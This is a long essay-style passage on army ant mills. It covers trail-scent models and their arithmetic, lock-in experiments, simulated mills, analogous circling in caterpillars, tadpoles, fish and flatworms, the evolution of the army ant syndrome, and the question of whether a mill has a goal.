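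Group size can change what ants do even if each ant follows the same rules. Franks describes simulations of ants choosing between two routes to food, in which small colonies were more likely to settle on the longer one. The risk was greatest when few ants left the nest and each had a large influence on the others. One ant that happened to take the longer route could recruit others before any had tried the shorter one.

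Small groups should also find it easier to agree on a direction. If 50 ants start in random directions, those going one way typically outnumber the rest by about six, or 11 percent of the group. With 5,000 ants, the difference would be about 56, or 1 percent. A large group also spreads over a longer trail, where ants on separate stretches could settle on opposite directions before the two streams met.

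A hundred ants on a flat surface differ from a colony in much more than number. The colony has a queen, young, a nest and trails that lead to it, and it hunts prey on uneven ground. The hundred ants have none of these, and any of the differences could explain their circling. The comparison therefore doesn't show that one hundred, a round number, is a threshold, and Beebe's mill probably contained tens of thousands of ants.

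A case from Arizona suggests that small numbers alone don't make army ants mill. Topoff and colleagues found a small colony of *Neivamyrmex nigrescens*, the species that Wheeler had seen milling in captivity. Only a few dozen workers took part in its raids, and the nest held between 100 and 200 mature workers, about 50 young ones, and no queen or brood. The ants still raided along a route up to 50 meters from the nest, and the researchers mention no circling. The colony was about as small as Franks's group of a hundred ants, but it still had a nest and a trail that led back to it.

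## What keeps the loop of scent going?

The scent on a closed trail fades constantly, so the loop lasts only while ants keep replacing it. The number of ants needed depends on the loop's length, the ants' speed and how quickly the scent evaporates.

### How few ants can keep a loop marked?

Suppose $N$ ants run at speed $v$ round a loop of length $L$. Each ant lays an amount $q$ of scent per unit of distance, and the scent decays at a rate $k$. The amount of scent on each unit of trail, $C$, then changes at the rate

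$$\frac{dC}{dt}=\frac{Nqv}{L}-kC$$

The first term is the scent that the ants add and the second is the scent that evaporates. More scent on the ground means more evaporation, so $C$ rises until the two terms are equal. It settles at

$$C^*=\frac{Nqv}{Lk}$$

The strength of the scent along the loop is proportional to the number of ants divided by the loop's length. Watmough and Edelstein-Keshet's model of army ant raids balances the scent gained and lost in a similar way, with ants adding to the trail at a constant rate and the trail decaying exponentially.

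If ants can't follow a trail with less scent than $C_{\min}$, the smallest number of ants that can keep the loop going is

$$N_{\min}=\frac{C_{\min}Lk}{qv}$$

An ant runs one lap in time $L/v$, and the scent lasts for an average time of $1/k$. If ants need the scent of $m$ fresh passes to follow a trail, then $N_{\min}$ is $m$ times the lap time divided by the scent's average lifetime.

Ants walking at 6 centimeters a second, about the speed Beebe timed, would take 102 minutes to complete a loop as long as his, 366 meters. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the scent lasts ten minutes on average and that ants need the scent of two fresh passes to follow the trail. The smallest number of ants that could keep the loop going is then 2 × 102 ÷ 10, or about 21. Beebe's column probably had tens of thousands.

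A small loop needs even fewer ants. At ordinary trail speed, an ant runs a ring one meter around in about eight seconds, so with the same scent, one ant would lay about forty times as much as the ring needs. It probably wouldn't circle for long, though, because at the estimated rate of one slip a minute, it would stray after about eight laps.

The formula assumes that the ants spread themselves evenly round the loop. If they all walk in one bunch, the scent at any point has almost a full lap to fade before they come back, and they need

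$$N_{\min}=m\left(e^{kL/v}-1\right)$$

This makes almost no difference for the meter-long ring. For a loop like Beebe's, it raises the minimum from 21 ants to about 52,000, because the scent has to last ten lifetimes between visits. The length of the column therefore matters more on a long loop than the number of ants.

Real ants have no sharp threshold for following a trail either. In *Thigmotaxis Mediates Trail Odour Disruption*, a study of Argentine ants, more than 90 percent of the ants reached food along trails of gland extract at every strength from 0.1 to 100 picograms per centimeter. At 0.009 picograms per centimeter only 20 percent arrived, and at 0.001 the ants did not follow the trail. A worker's abdomen held 3.7 nanograms of the main trail compound on average, enough to mark about 370 meters at 0.1 picograms per centimeter. Army ants may differ, and no ant empties its gland in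 one walk, but an ant that walks a path once could well leave a trail that others can follow.

### How long does a mill last as ants drop out?

If the same share of the remaining ants drops out every hour, the loop stays marked for

$$t=t_{1/2}\,\log_2\frac{N_0}{N_{\min}}$$

where $N_0$ is the number of ants at the start and $t_{1/2}$ is the time in which half of them drop out. Suppose 40,000 ants start on the 366-meter loop and half drop out every three hours. Their number falls to 21 after about 33 hours. Starting with 80,000 ants would add only three hours, while halving the rate at which they drop out would double the whole time. The stamina of the ants matters much more than their number.

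The steady rate is a simplification. Tired ants probably drop out faster toward the end, and a few hundred survivors are unlikely to stay evenly spaced, so real mills should break up earlier than this.

Beebe's mill broke up earlier. The ants were still walking in a line when the stray ant led them off the beach. If there was one ant every ten centimeters, the loop held more than 3,600 ants, far above the 21 in the illustration. So unless army ant scent fades in much less than ten minutes, his ants left the loop for some reason other than the scent running out.

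### How a small difference in scent grows

For a loop to last, ants must also keep following it when they could go elsewhere. Jean-Louis Deneubourg and colleagues (1989) modelled this kind of choice in *The blind leading the blind: Modelling chemically mediated army ant raid patterns*. Franks, a coauthor, sums up the model as "traffic attracts traffic".

The ants in the model start from a nest on a grid. At each step, an outgoing ant may stay where it is or move on to one of two points ahead, left or right. If these points hold $L$ and $R$ units of scent (in this model $L$ means "left", not the length of a loop), the chance that the ant moves is

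$$p_{\text{move}}=\frac{1}{2}\left[1+\tanh\left(\frac{L+R}{100}-1\right)\right]$$

On unmarked ground, the ant moves in only 12 percent of steps. This rises to 50 percent with 100 units of scent ahead and 88 percent with 200 units. Ants therefore hesitate at the front of a raid and run quickly along established trails, much as speed measurements later showed in 1991.

An ant that moves goes left with probability

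$$p_{\text{left}}=\frac{(5+L)^2}{(5+L)^2+(5+R)^2}$$

The 5 keeps faint traces from having much effect, and the square makes the ants favor the stronger side out of proportion to its scent. Outgoing ants add one unit of scent at each point, and ants carrying prey home add ten. They stop adding scent at points that are already heavily marked. One-thirtieth of the scent evaporates at every step.

In a simplified calculation of the square's effect, ten ants reach the same fork at every step, and all move on without returning. The left branch starts with 15 units of scent and the right with 10.

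| Step | Scent on the left | Scent on the right | Share of ants going left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 15 | 10 | 64% |
| 5 | 45 | 23 | 77% |
| 10 | 76 | 28 | 86% |
| In the long run | 300 | less than 0.1 | more than 99.9% |

At first the left branch has 60 percent of the scent but attracts 64 percent of the ants. The scent they leave raises that branch's share, which attracts a larger share of the next ants. If the ants chose strictly in proportion to the scent, the share going left would still average 60 percent a thousand steps later.

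Perna and colleagues explain how the square can be consistent with the finding that single Argentine ants turn in simple proportion to the difference in scent. The steeper formula came from experiments that counted how many ants took each branch of a bridge, and one experiment in a corridor gave a fourth power. When Perna and colleagues added random error to the direction of each ant's proportional turns, they derived a similarly steep choice between branches. So ants can abandon the branch with less scent even if no ant reacts disproportionately to scent.

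The raid model can't produce a mill, because its outgoing ants only step away from the nest and its returning ants only step toward it. But it can show why an existing loop is hard to replace. Suppose a new, unscented branch opens once the left branch holds 300 units of scent. An ant at the fork takes the new branch with a probability of about 1 in 3,700. At ten ants a step, that happens about once every 370 steps, and each ant's mark vanishes long before the next ant takes that branch.

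### Colonies that stay with a worse choice

Lock-in is a state that positive feedback maintains even when a better alternative exists. Simon Goss and colleagues produced it in a laboratory experiment, described in *Self-organized shortcuts in the Argentine ant* (1989). They connected a nest to food by a bridge with two branches, one twice as long as the other. When both branches were open from the start, most ants came to use the short one, because ants that took it returned sooner and marked it more often. But when only the long branch was open for the first 30 minutes, most ants kept using it after the short one opened.

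Black garden ants did better in a similar test that Ralph Beckers and colleagues describe in *Trails and U-turns in the selection of a path* (1992). Ants on the long branch often turned back when it led them away from their goal, and the colonies could switch to a short branch that opened later. These ants had some sense of where they were going, apart from the scent, and acted on it, while ants in a mill show no sign of having such a sense or acting on it.

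Garden ants can still get stuck on poor food. In *Collective decision making through food recruitment* (1990), Beckers and colleagues gave colonies a weak sugar solution, then a richer one. The garden ants stayed with the weak one. Pavement ants, whose scouts also lead groups of nestmates to food, switched to the richer one.

Distance can have the same effect as a late start. Franks describes simulations in which a poor food source near the nest draws all the traffic, and the colony never concentrates on a richer one beyond a certain distance, however rich it is. In these simulations, recruitment methods that lead to quick decisions also lead to more mistakes.

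The faster scent fades, the more easily a colony gets out of such a state. In *A stochastic model of ant trail following with two pheromones*, each mark disappears after 100 or 200 seconds, depending on the scent. When Malíčková and colleagues moved the food, the old trail was effectively gone after about 300 seconds, and the simulated ants had a new one after another 300. If the scent had lasted longer, they would have kept visiting the empty spot longer.

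#### Do army ants stop raiding to start afresh?

Army ants can become locked into a way of hunting, according to Franks. A colony that finds other ants' nests, which are large but far apart, splits its raid into many small swarms. These rarely catch jumping insects, because an insect that jumps is unlikely to land back in a small swarm. The colony therefore keeps finding ant nests, and the pattern of the raid stays the same. A colony that starts out with a large, dense swarm catches jumping insects and may still be able to switch to ant nests.

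Franks suggests that army ants may stop raiding from time to time partly to reset their search. A break lets the trails fade, and the next raid can form around whatever prey the ants then find.

During the weeks when an army ant colony usually moves every evening, it sometimes stays where it is. *Spatial Patterns in Army Ant Foraging and Migration*, a study of *E. burchellii* on Barro Colorado Island, cites a count of 121 such days out of 860. The next day, the colony raids in a new direction, so the previous day's trail doesn't draw the ants back, even though it starts at the same nest.

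That doesn't show that resetting is the purpose of the break. Army ants might rest at night for other reasons, and they may avoid yesterday's trail rather than lose it. A better test would be to keep the old trail fresh overnight with extract from the ants' glands and see whether the colony repeats its raid.

A mill would also end if all the ants stopped at the same time for long enough. On the 366-meter loop in the illustration, with 40,000 ants, the scent would stay strong enough to follow for about 76 minutes after the last ant had passed, so the ants would have to rest for longer than that. If only some of them rested, those still walking would keep the trail fresh.

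### Two simulated mills

Mills form in both the two-pheromone model and a later model by Ria Das, but for quite different reasons. Neither model includes contact between ants, so any circling must come from scent and the ants' own way of moving.

The two-pheromone model simulates 150 ants moving between a nest and food 15 centimeters away. Their size and speed are those of pharaoh ants, which are about 2 millimeters long. An ant looking for food lays scent A and follows scent B, while an ant looking for the nest lays B and follows A. Normally this works well, because scent A comes from the direction of the nest and scent B from the direction of the food.

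The same rule lets an outgoing ant and a returning ant trap each other. Each lays the scent that the other follows, so if they happen to be in the right positions, they follow each other in a circle. More ants of either kind can join, since the circle contains both scents.

These circles don't last. In one run, a small group was milling near the food 750 seconds after the start, and the group had grown by 770 seconds. At about 778 seconds it broke up, and many of the ants found the food almost at once.

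The simulation's rules also limit how long a mill can last. An ant can lay scent for 80 seconds before it runs out, and it gets more only at the food or the nest, which a circling ant never reaches. Once laid, scent A lasts 200 seconds and scent B lasts 100, so unless new ants join, all the scent in a mill is gone within 280 seconds. Real army ants have no such known limit, and Beebe's ants circled for more than a day.

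Malíčková and colleagues also consider ants that lay and follow only one scent. They write that such ants could mill uselessly until the scent was gone, but they did not simulate this case, which is closer to how most models treat army ants. If the ants kept laying scent as they circled, it would last until too few of them were left to renew it.

Das (2017), in *Exploring the Ant Mill*, treats the ants as a continuous fluid instead of following each one. Das combines reinforcement, in which ants move toward scent that other ants have laid, with memory, the tendency of an ant to keep going the way it is already going. The equations for the scent $g$ and the velocity $\mathbf{v}$ are

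$$\frac{\partial g}{\partial t}=\lambda\rho-g,\qquad \frac{d\mathbf{v}}{dt}=b\,\nabla g$$

where $\rho$ is the density of ants, $\lambda$ is the rate at which they lay scent, and $b$ is how strongly a difference in scent changes their course. In a steady circle of radius $r$ this gives

$$\frac{v^2}{r}=-b\,\frac{dg}{dr}$$

When an ant uses both memory and scent, the pull of the scent bends its path into a circle, as gravity bends a planet's. An ant with memory but no scent to follow would run off in a straight line, while one that only followed the scent would head for the center, where the scent is strongest.

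Das finds a steady circular solution and reports that it is stable when $b$ is large, but the test behind this result is too weak. Das builds a matrix $M$ that describes how small disturbances change, and counts the circle as stable if the norm of $I-M\Delta t$ (roughly, the most that this matrix can stretch anything) is greater than 1. Stability requires every disturbance to shrink, but a matrix can pass this test when one disturbance shrinks and another grows. For example, with $M=\begin{pmatrix}-1&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix}$ and $\Delta t=0.1$, the norm is 1.1, yet the second disturbance grows without limit.

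The steady circle has another problem. A third equation describes how ants spread out at random and drift toward scent. In the steady state, its solution is

$$r\,\frac{\alpha}{\alpha+\beta\lambda\rho}\,\frac{d\rho}{dr}=\text{constant}$$

where $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are positive constants that set how ants respond to the scent. The left side measures how many ants cross each circle round the center. In a closed mill, no ants enter in the middle or leave at the edge, so the constant must be zero. The density is then the same everywhere, the scent is too, and nothing bends the ants' paths. Das's circle can exist only if new ants keep appearing on the inside and others keep disappearing on the outside.

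In the two-pheromone model, mills form by themselves but soon break up. Das's model produces a steady circle that needs a constant supply of ants and may not be stable. Das does point out that scent alone gives an ant no reason to keep moving forward, so a model of a lasting mill probably needs to include something else that does.

### Is a mill held together by scent or by contact?

Ants in a mill respond to both scent and contact, but only the response to scent is stigmergy. One way to judge which matters more is to compare how many ants each would need to keep the mill going.

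Army ants react to each other at about 1.2 centimeters. For every ant on a loop to have another within reach, there must be at least one ant every 1.2 centimeters. That is about 30,000 ants on a loop as long as Beebe's, compared with 21 to keep the scent going in the illustration. In general, the ratio between the two numbers is

$$\frac{N_{\text{contact}}}{N_{\text{scent}}}=\frac{v}{k\,m\,d}$$

where $d$ is the distance at which ants react to each other. The length of the loop cancels out. With the same invented scent, contact takes about 1,500 times as many ants as scent does, on a small ring as well as on a large loop. As ants drop out, the chain of contact should therefore break long before the scent fades.

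How far this holds depends on how long army ant scent lasts, and the evidence on that is poor. Watmough and Edelstein-Keshet found very little information on the rate of decay. They give a rate of 10 per minute for "most species of trail following ants", which would mean an average lifetime of six seconds. They may have meant a lifetime of ten minutes. Perna and colleagues assumed, rather than measured, a half-life of 30 minutes for Argentine ants when checking their results.

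The measured lifetimes of other ants' scent trails range from minutes to days. In *Conditional Use of Social and Private Information Guides House-Hunting Ants*, all the tested workers of *Myrmecina nipponica* followed a trail up to four hours after other ants had laid it, and the trail had some influence for about 24 hours. This species isn't an army ant, and the trails were indoors, away from rain and sun.

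The comparison doesn't depend much on exactly how long the scent lasts. If it lasted only six seconds, contact would still require 15 times as many ants as scent would. If it lasted four hours, a single ant could keep Beebe's whole loop marked, and even ants walking in one bunch could find their own trail again.

The rainstorm that interrupted Beebe's mill doesn't narrow the range of possible scent lifetimes much. According to the calculation for resting ants, scent with a ten-minute lifetime could have lasted through the hour of rain if the water had not washed it away.

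A long, thin mill must depend mostly on scent, because most of its ants don't always have a neighbor close enough to follow. A small, crowded one might keep turning with no scent at all. An experimenter could test this by sliding a clean sheet under the ants. If they kept circling, contact would be enough to sustain the mill, at least until they had marked the new surface. To test whether scent alone is enough, the experimenter could remove the ants and release new ones on the old ring one at a time. The record-player experiment was similar, but it used scent from gland extract and followed each ant for less than one lap.

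### What breaks a loop?

The ants in a mill replace the scent as it fades, so decay alone does not end a mill that still has enough ants. Decay matters when the ants stop walking the loop, or when they bunch together and leave part of it unvisited for too long.

A mill with too few ants will eventually end, possibly quickly. Watmough and Edelstein-Keshet assume that ants off the trail find it again at a rate proportional to the amount of trail around them. If the same holds for the strength of the scent, strays wander for twice as long when the loop has half as much scent. That leaves fewer ants on the loop to mark it, so the scent weakens further and strays take even longer to return, reversing the positive feedback that built the loop.

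A stray ant can also lead others away, but only from a faint trail. Suppose an ant leaves the loop and lays one unit of scent on new ground. By Deneubourg and colleagues' formula, the next ant has about a 1 in 2,600 chance of following the stray if the loop holds 300 units of scent, and a 26 percent chance if the loop has faded to 5 units. This may be why one exhausted ant could redirect what was left of Beebe's column, although his ants may also have followed the stray by touch.

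The fourth possibility is a trail from outside, such as a raid column that crosses the loop. If its scent is as strong as the loop's, then by the formula half the ants will take it each time they reach the crossing. After five laps, no more than 1 in 32 would still be circling, and probably fewer, since the loop gets weaker as ants leave. Ants that tend to keep going straight might stay on the loop more often than this. If the outside trail led back to a living colony, the ants that took it would also be safe, unlike ants that leave a mill because the scent has gone.

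## Is milling ever useful, and why do army ants still do it?

Nobody has found any benefit to army ants from milling, but some other animals may benefit from moving in a circle. *Collective Vortex Behaviors* (Delcourt, Bode and Denoël, 2016) reviews mills in organisms from bacteria to humans. The cases differ in whether the organisms respond to a trace and whether they benefit from circling.

| Animal | Do they respond to a trace? | Do they benefit? |
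|---|---|---|
| Army ants | Yes, scent | No known benefit |
| Pine processionary caterpillars | Yes, silk | No known benefit |
| Spadefoot toad tadpoles | Yes, a current they create | Probably, by getting more food |
| Schooling fish | No | Several proposals, none confirmed |
| *Symsagittifera roscoffensis*, a marine worm | Unknown | Possibly, by gathering in sunlight |

The tadpoles show that a mill can depend on a trace and still be useful. As they swim, their tails push water along and stir up food from the pond bottom. Other tadpoles turn to face the current and strengthen it with their own tails. Delcourt and colleagues count this as stigmergy, with the current as the trace. In experiments by Bazazi and colleagues (2012), a patch of food in the middle of the tank set off milling, and hungry groups milled more often. The tadpoles' current carries food, whereas the scent on a closed ant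 trail shows only that ants have walked there.

### Caterpillars on the rim of a vase

Pine processionary caterpillars leave their nest at night to eat pine needles, then follow a trail of silk home. The caterpillar at the front lays a thread, and each one behind it adds another. They walk in single file, each touching the rear of the one ahead, so they follow both a trail and the animal in front, as army ants do.

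The French naturalist Jean-Henri Fabre describes getting these caterpillars to walk in a closed loop in *The Life of the Caterpillar* (Fabre, 1916). On 30 January 1896, he saw a long file of them climb a palm vase in his greenhouse and start walking round the rim. Within a quarter of an hour, the file had closed into a ring. Fabre then swept away the caterpillars still climbing and brushed off every thread between the rim and the ground.

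The caterpillars stayed on the rim for seven days. It was 1.35 meters around, and they walked at about 9 centimeters a minute. Fabre didn't count the laps but estimated them by assuming that the caterpillars had rested half the time. That left 84 hours of walking, or 453 meters and 335 laps. If they had rested two-thirds of the time, they would have completed about 224 laps. An army ant at its ordinary trail speed would cover 453 meters in about an hour.

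Silk lasts much longer than scent, which made the caterpillars' loop harder to escape. They stopped walking in the cold of night and set off again along the same silk ribbon when they warmed up in the morning. If all the ants in a mill rested for long enough, their scent trail would fade.

The closed ring also had no leader. In an ordinary procession, the leader swings its head from side to side and tests the ground while the others follow. Fabre therefore expected the caterpillars to escape once something broke the ring. After a hard frost, he found them huddled in two heaps, which became two files with a leader each. The leaders searched for a while, but the files met and the ring closed again. Cold and exhaustion broke it several more times, with the same result.

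The caterpillars' habit of following silk kept them on the rim for a week, but it also got them home once a few strays had laid silk leading down. On the sixth day, one caterpillar slipped under the ledge and four others followed. They went halfway down the vase, climbed back up and rejoined the ring. Two days later, the rest began to come down along the silk the five had laid, and by sunset they were all back in the nest.

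The caterpillars circled for seven days partly because Fabre had brushed away the silk they laid on their way up. His experiment shows how long they can stay on a loop with no side trails, but not how long they would stay on one in a pine tree. Fabre wrote that such a circuit was unknown under ordinary conditions.

Delcourt and colleagues also report an ant mill that lasted seven days, which they attribute to Schneirla. The duration needs checking against his paper, because in the same section they mistakenly give the length of another mill, Beebe's loop, as its diameter.

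### Fish that mill for a few seconds

Fish respond directly to their neighbors, so they can mill without leaving a trail. Tunstrøm and colleagues (2013) filmed undisturbed golden shiners, a small freshwater fish, in a tank. The shiners kept switching between a loose swarm, a school heading in one direction, and a mill. According to Delcourt and colleagues, their mills last a few seconds or minutes.

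Simulations can reproduce these changes with three rules. Each fish turns away from neighbors that are very close, matches the direction of those a little farther off, and swims toward those farther away still. If fish match directions only at short range but are attracted to each other at long range, they circle the middle of the group. If they match directions over a longer range, the whole group swims off together. A group that is already milling may continue after its rules change to ones that wouldn't have started a mill.

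Researchers have suggested many benefits of milling. Fish in a ring can watch for predators on all sides, and an alarm might spread quickly between neighbors facing the same way. A mill could also keep an undecided school in one place until some fish lead it away.

The evidence for these benefits is mixed and comes mostly from simulations. In one by Kunz and colleagues (2006), prey that evolved under attack most often formed schools heading in one direction, and second most often formed mills. In another, by Wood and Ackland (2007), milling in slow-moving groups did not change how many prey the predators caught. Delcourt and colleagues conclude that better access to food is the only proposed benefit of milling that has empirical support in any animal.

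In *Plant–animal worms round themselves up in circular mills on the beach*, Sendova-Franks, Franks and Worley (2018) are more confident, calling fish mills adaptive because fish always move. But Delcourt and colleagues note that very few species, including tuna and some sharks, must keep swimming to breathe, so most fish could slow down.

Fish mills may persist even if they have no benefit. A minute of circling does a fish little harm, and the rules that produce mills also produce schools. Natural selection can't remove mills alone if any change to those rules would also alter schools.

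### Worms that may gather to sunbathe

*Symsagittifera roscoffensis* is a green flatworm, less than 2 millimeters long on average, that lives on beaches along the eastern Atlantic. It gets all its food from algae inside its body, so it needs sunlight. At low tide, the worms come up into shallow pools on the sand and form dense green films held together by mucus.

Nigel Franks, who had studied milling in army ants, noticed that these worms also mill when there are enough of them in a dish. In *Social Behaviour and Collective Motion in Plant-Animal Worms* (2016), Franks, Worley and colleagues watched 85 dishes with different densities of worms for an hour. The chance of a mill rose abruptly with density. The mills often formed well away from the sides, so the worms weren't just following the wall. Simulated worms that reacted only to close neighbors formed mills too.

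It isn't clear whether the worms follow a trace. Franks told Yong (2016), in *Weird Worms Swim in Huge Green Circles*, that the worms might release a chemical that others follow, or might react to turbulence in the water. Théraulaz, who studies collective motion, points out in the same article that many rules can produce the same pattern. The simulation therefore doesn't show which rules real worms use.

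Some scientists doubted that the worms milled outside the laboratory. In June 2017, Sendova-Franks and colleagues spent five days on a beach in Guernsey, photographing the sand around ten marked boulders once a day. They saw four mills in pools about 5 millimeters deep, two near the boulders during the daily survey and two elsewhere by chance. One of the four was a pair of mills side by side, each 20 to 30 millimeters across, turning in opposite directions.

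They think that a mill gathers scattered worms into a film. Worms join on the outside and push those already circling toward the middle, where the crowd eventually stops. A small mill should therefore have an empty center, and a large one should fill up. The mills they filmed fit this pattern, but they filmed only three. A film might keep the worms in place on the sand and expose their algae to more light.

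Sendova-Franks and colleagues also take the frequency of the mills as support for this idea, but this is weak evidence because a harmless by-product could be just as common. Three of the four mills occurred on the same day. There were patches of worms around all ten boulders on all five days, but the researchers saw only two mills in those fifty checks.

The researchers may have arrived too late to see most of the milling. On 11 June, the first patches appeared shortly after 11 a.m., and they photographed the boulders about six hours later. A camera fixed above a pool from the moment the worms surfaced could show whether mills come before films. An experimenter would then need to test whether worms that mill form denser films, and whether their algae capture more light as a result. Sendova-Franks and colleagues also want to know whether a mill can carry worms to a new spot as well as gather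 them.

### Did army ants inherit the problem from one ancestor?

There is no comparable proposal for how milling might help army ants. Frédéric Delsuc's *Army Ants Trapped by Evolution* (2003) gives a historical explanation for why natural selection hasn't removed the behavior. Army ants hunt in groups, move often and have specialized wingless queens, a combination biologists call the army ant syndrome. Delsuc argued that army ants inherited this way of life as a whole and cannot easily evolve out of it. A worker that loses its colony still follows the ants around it because it has no way of living alone.

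Delsuc was building on a new result from Seán Brady's *Evolution of the Army Ant Syndrome* (2003). Biologists had long thought that army ants evolved separately in the Old World and the New World, partly because their queens can't fly and the ants spread poorly. Brady compared four genes and the ants' anatomy, and concluded that all army ants descend from one ancestor that lived about 100 million years ago and already had the syndrome. No known descendant has lost any part of it. This made army ants look stuck with the habits they inherited from that ancestor.

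Borowiec (2019), in *Convergent Evolution of the Army Ant Syndrome and Congruence in Big-Data Phylogenetics*, tested the single-origin hypothesis with far more data, using 2,166 stretches of DNA from all 27 genera in the subfamily that includes army ants. In the analyses that Borowiec considers most reliable, New World army ants are more closely related to some New World ants that aren't army ants than to the army ants of Africa and Asia. The syndrome therefore probably evolved twice.

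Not every analysis gave this result. When Borowiec used all the loci, some methods placed *Aenictus*, an Old World army ant, next to the New World army ants, and one grouped all army ants together. *Aenictus* DNA has changed a great deal, and fast-changing lineages can come to resemble each other by chance. When Borowiec left *Aenictus* out, the analysis again placed the New World army ants among their New World relatives. Analyses of the slowest-changing fifth of the data, and of protein sequences, also supported two origins. Borowiec chose these subsets after seeing the conflict, but did so because fast-changing DNA is known to be more likely to mislead the methods that build family trees.

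Later papers accept that the army ant syndrome evolved twice. *An Eocene army ant*, which describes the oldest known army ant fossil, places one origin in the American tropics and the other in Africa. *Independent evolution of a living bridge in the old world army ant* (2026) also accepts this view, but it cites Borowiec for it, so it isn't independent evidence.

Two origins weaken the part of Delsuc's argument that relies on a single inheritance. If two lineages evolved the same way of life independently, it probably has large advantages, and its spread isn't the legacy of one ancient accident. A single origin could still fit Borowiec's tree if the syndrome arose earlier and several related lineages then lost it, but those losses would weaken the idea of a trap even more.

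Borowiec agrees that every known army ant species has the full syndrome, so each of the two lineages has kept it for tens of millions of years. This could mean that the ants can't change, as Delsuc suggests, or that ants that changed did worse. We can't tell which from the family tree.

All recorded army ant mills involve New World species, and the only army ants in Delcourt and colleagues' table of mills are *Eciton*. If Old World army ants, which evolved the same way of life separately, also mill when cut off from their colonies, that way of life is probably responsible. If they don't, the cause may be something the New World ants inherited.

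### Is milling too rare and cheap for selection to remove?

A simpler explanation is that mills do colonies very little harm compared with the benefits of following trails. Delcourt and colleagues take this view, arguing that selection against the habits that sometimes lead to mills would, on average, leave the insects worse off.

Workers don't found colonies, so their deaths matter to selection only through the effect on the colony. Army ant colonies have tens of thousands of ants, and often millions, according to Harvard University's *How army ants' iconic mass raids evolved*. If 500 workers from a colony of half a million die in a mill, the colony loses only 0.1 percent of its workers.

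Suppose a mutation makes ants more likely to leave a loop but also makes them worse at following useful trails. It benefits the colony only if

$$s\,m\,n > x\,G$$

Here $m$ is the number of mills a colony has in a year, $n$ is the number of workers that die in each, and $s$ is the share of those deaths that the mutation prevents. $G$ is the number of extra workers the colony can raise in a year because of trail following, and $x$ is the share of that gain the colony loses because of the mutation.

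As an invented example, suppose a colony has one mill a month, each killing 500 ants, and trail following lets it raise 500,000 workers a year. A mutation that prevented half of the mill deaths would save 3,000 workers a year, but it would still be harmful if it reduced the benefit of trail following by more than 0.6 percent. If the colony instead lost 40,000 workers in one large mill every year, the mutation would be harmful only if it reduced that benefit by more than 4 percent.

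The calculation leaves out the queen, whose death in a mill would end the colony. Losses would also matter more to a small colony, such as one that has just split from another.

This explanation is incomplete because it assumes that ants can't avoid mills without becoming worse at following useful trails. Black garden ants follow scent but often turn back when a path leads them away from their goal. Army ants may have part of the ability needed to do this, since they recover their direction when someone turns them around on a raid trail.

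Such a safeguard might have greater drawbacks for army ants than for garden ants. An army ant's nest moves so often that a remembered direction soon becomes useless, and a worker that left the crowd too readily might get lost more often than one that stayed. This fits well with the part of Delsuc's argument that still stands. The ants' inherited way of life could explain the safeguard's drawbacks, and mills are so rare that it would bring little benefit.

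Delcourt and colleagues raise another possibility, that insects mill mostly in conditions they didn't evolve to cope with. People contributed to several of the best-known cases. Wheeler's ants were captive, Beebe's party had poisoned the colony, and Fabre had brushed the vase clean. A widely shared video of an ant mill comes from a university campus in Venezuela. If mills seldom form on undisturbed forest floor, selection has had little chance to act against them. But rain, which has long been common in tropical forests, can apparently cut ants off without human help.

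### What would researchers need to count?

The explanation that mills do colonies little harm depends on how often mills happen and how many ants die in them, and researchers don't have either number. Javier David Uzcategui Gonzalez, the biologist who filmed the Venezuelan mill, called milling "very rare", as quoted by Schacht in *Death Spiral of Army Ants*. That is one person's impression, and someone who sees few mills may be looking in the wrong places.

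Following known colonies for a fixed number of days would give a better estimate. Observers would also have to search the ground around the raids, especially after heavy rain, and record even mills that last only a few minutes. If they saw none in about 1,100 days of watching, they could be roughly 95 percent confident that a colony has fewer than one mill a year. That assumes they would notice nearly every mill, which would be difficult in thick undergrowth.

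Observers could measure the losses by marking some of the milling ants with paint and counting how many return to the colony. Counting only bodies would miss ants that wandered off and died elsewhere. Observers should also note whether the mill included the queen or young, since a mill containing most of a colony harms it far more than a mill of stray workers.

Measuring the benefit of trail following would be harder. Clonal raider ants, relatives of army ants, might help, because researchers can keep them in the laboratory and breed mutants. An experimenter could compare ants that follow trails closely with ants that follow them less reliably, and measure how often each group mills and how much food it brings home. Clonal raider ants hunt in small groups, so the result might not apply to an army ant colony of half a million.

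If mills killed a few thousand workers a year in a large colony, the losses could be small enough to explain why army ants still form them. If mills destroyed one colony in ten each year, even a safeguard with fairly large drawbacks would benefit army ants overall. The lack of such a safeguard would then suggest that army ants can't easily evolve one, as Delsuc's argument implies.

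## In what sense does a mill have no goal?

The claim that a mill has no goal could be about the individual ant, the colony or the circle itself, and the answer is different for each.

### The ant, the colony and the circle

An ant in a mill keeps succeeding at its immediate task of following the trail. If Beebe's guess was right, some of his ants were still on the trail after fifteen laps.

Steering of this kind fits one of the earliest scientific definitions of purpose. In *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology*, a paper that helped found cybernetics (the study of control in animals and machines), Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow (1943) defined a goal as a final condition in which an object reaches a definite relation, in time or space, to another object or event. They argued that purposeful behavior requires negative feedback, in which the object's distance from the goal controls what it does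 next. An ant on a trail gets this feedback from the difference in scent between its antennae.

The ant can sense from the signal how far it is from the middle of the trail, but not where the trail ends. Rosenblueth and colleagues illustrate this limitation with a bloodhound, which follows a scent without predicting where its quarry will be.

The same ant can therefore be on course for one goal and not for another. Lee and McShea (2020), in *Operationalizing Goal Directedness*, measure persistence as how much more likely something is to move toward a goal than away from it, compared with chance. An ant on a circular mill approaches a nest outside the ring for half of each lap and moves away from it for the other half, so its persistence toward the nest is zero. Its persistence toward the middle of the trail is high, because it turns back whenever it strays a little. Lee and McShea intend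 these scores for comparing systems that people already agree are goal-directed, and they warn that the scores alone don't show that something has a goal.

A colony needs food, a place to spend the night, and care for its queen and young. Circling ants provide none of this. If a few hundred lost workers are circling, the rest of the colony carries on without them. In Beebe's case, the circle contained all that was left of the colony, along with its brood.

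Beebe's ants may still have been moving toward a new nest in some sense, even if no nest site lay ahead of them. Okasha (2022), in *Goal Attributions in Biology*, points out that a salmon can swim toward the stream where it hatched after that stream has dried up. Feedback alone can't explain this, because there are no signals from a stream that no longer exists. Okasha suggests that the animal may carry some inner representation of its goal. Nobody knows whether army ants have such a representation when they move to a new nest.

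An ant mill is a pattern of traffic and scent, not an animal. It can succeed or fail only if something gives it a standard to meet, and philosophers disagree about what could do that.

### What is trail following for?

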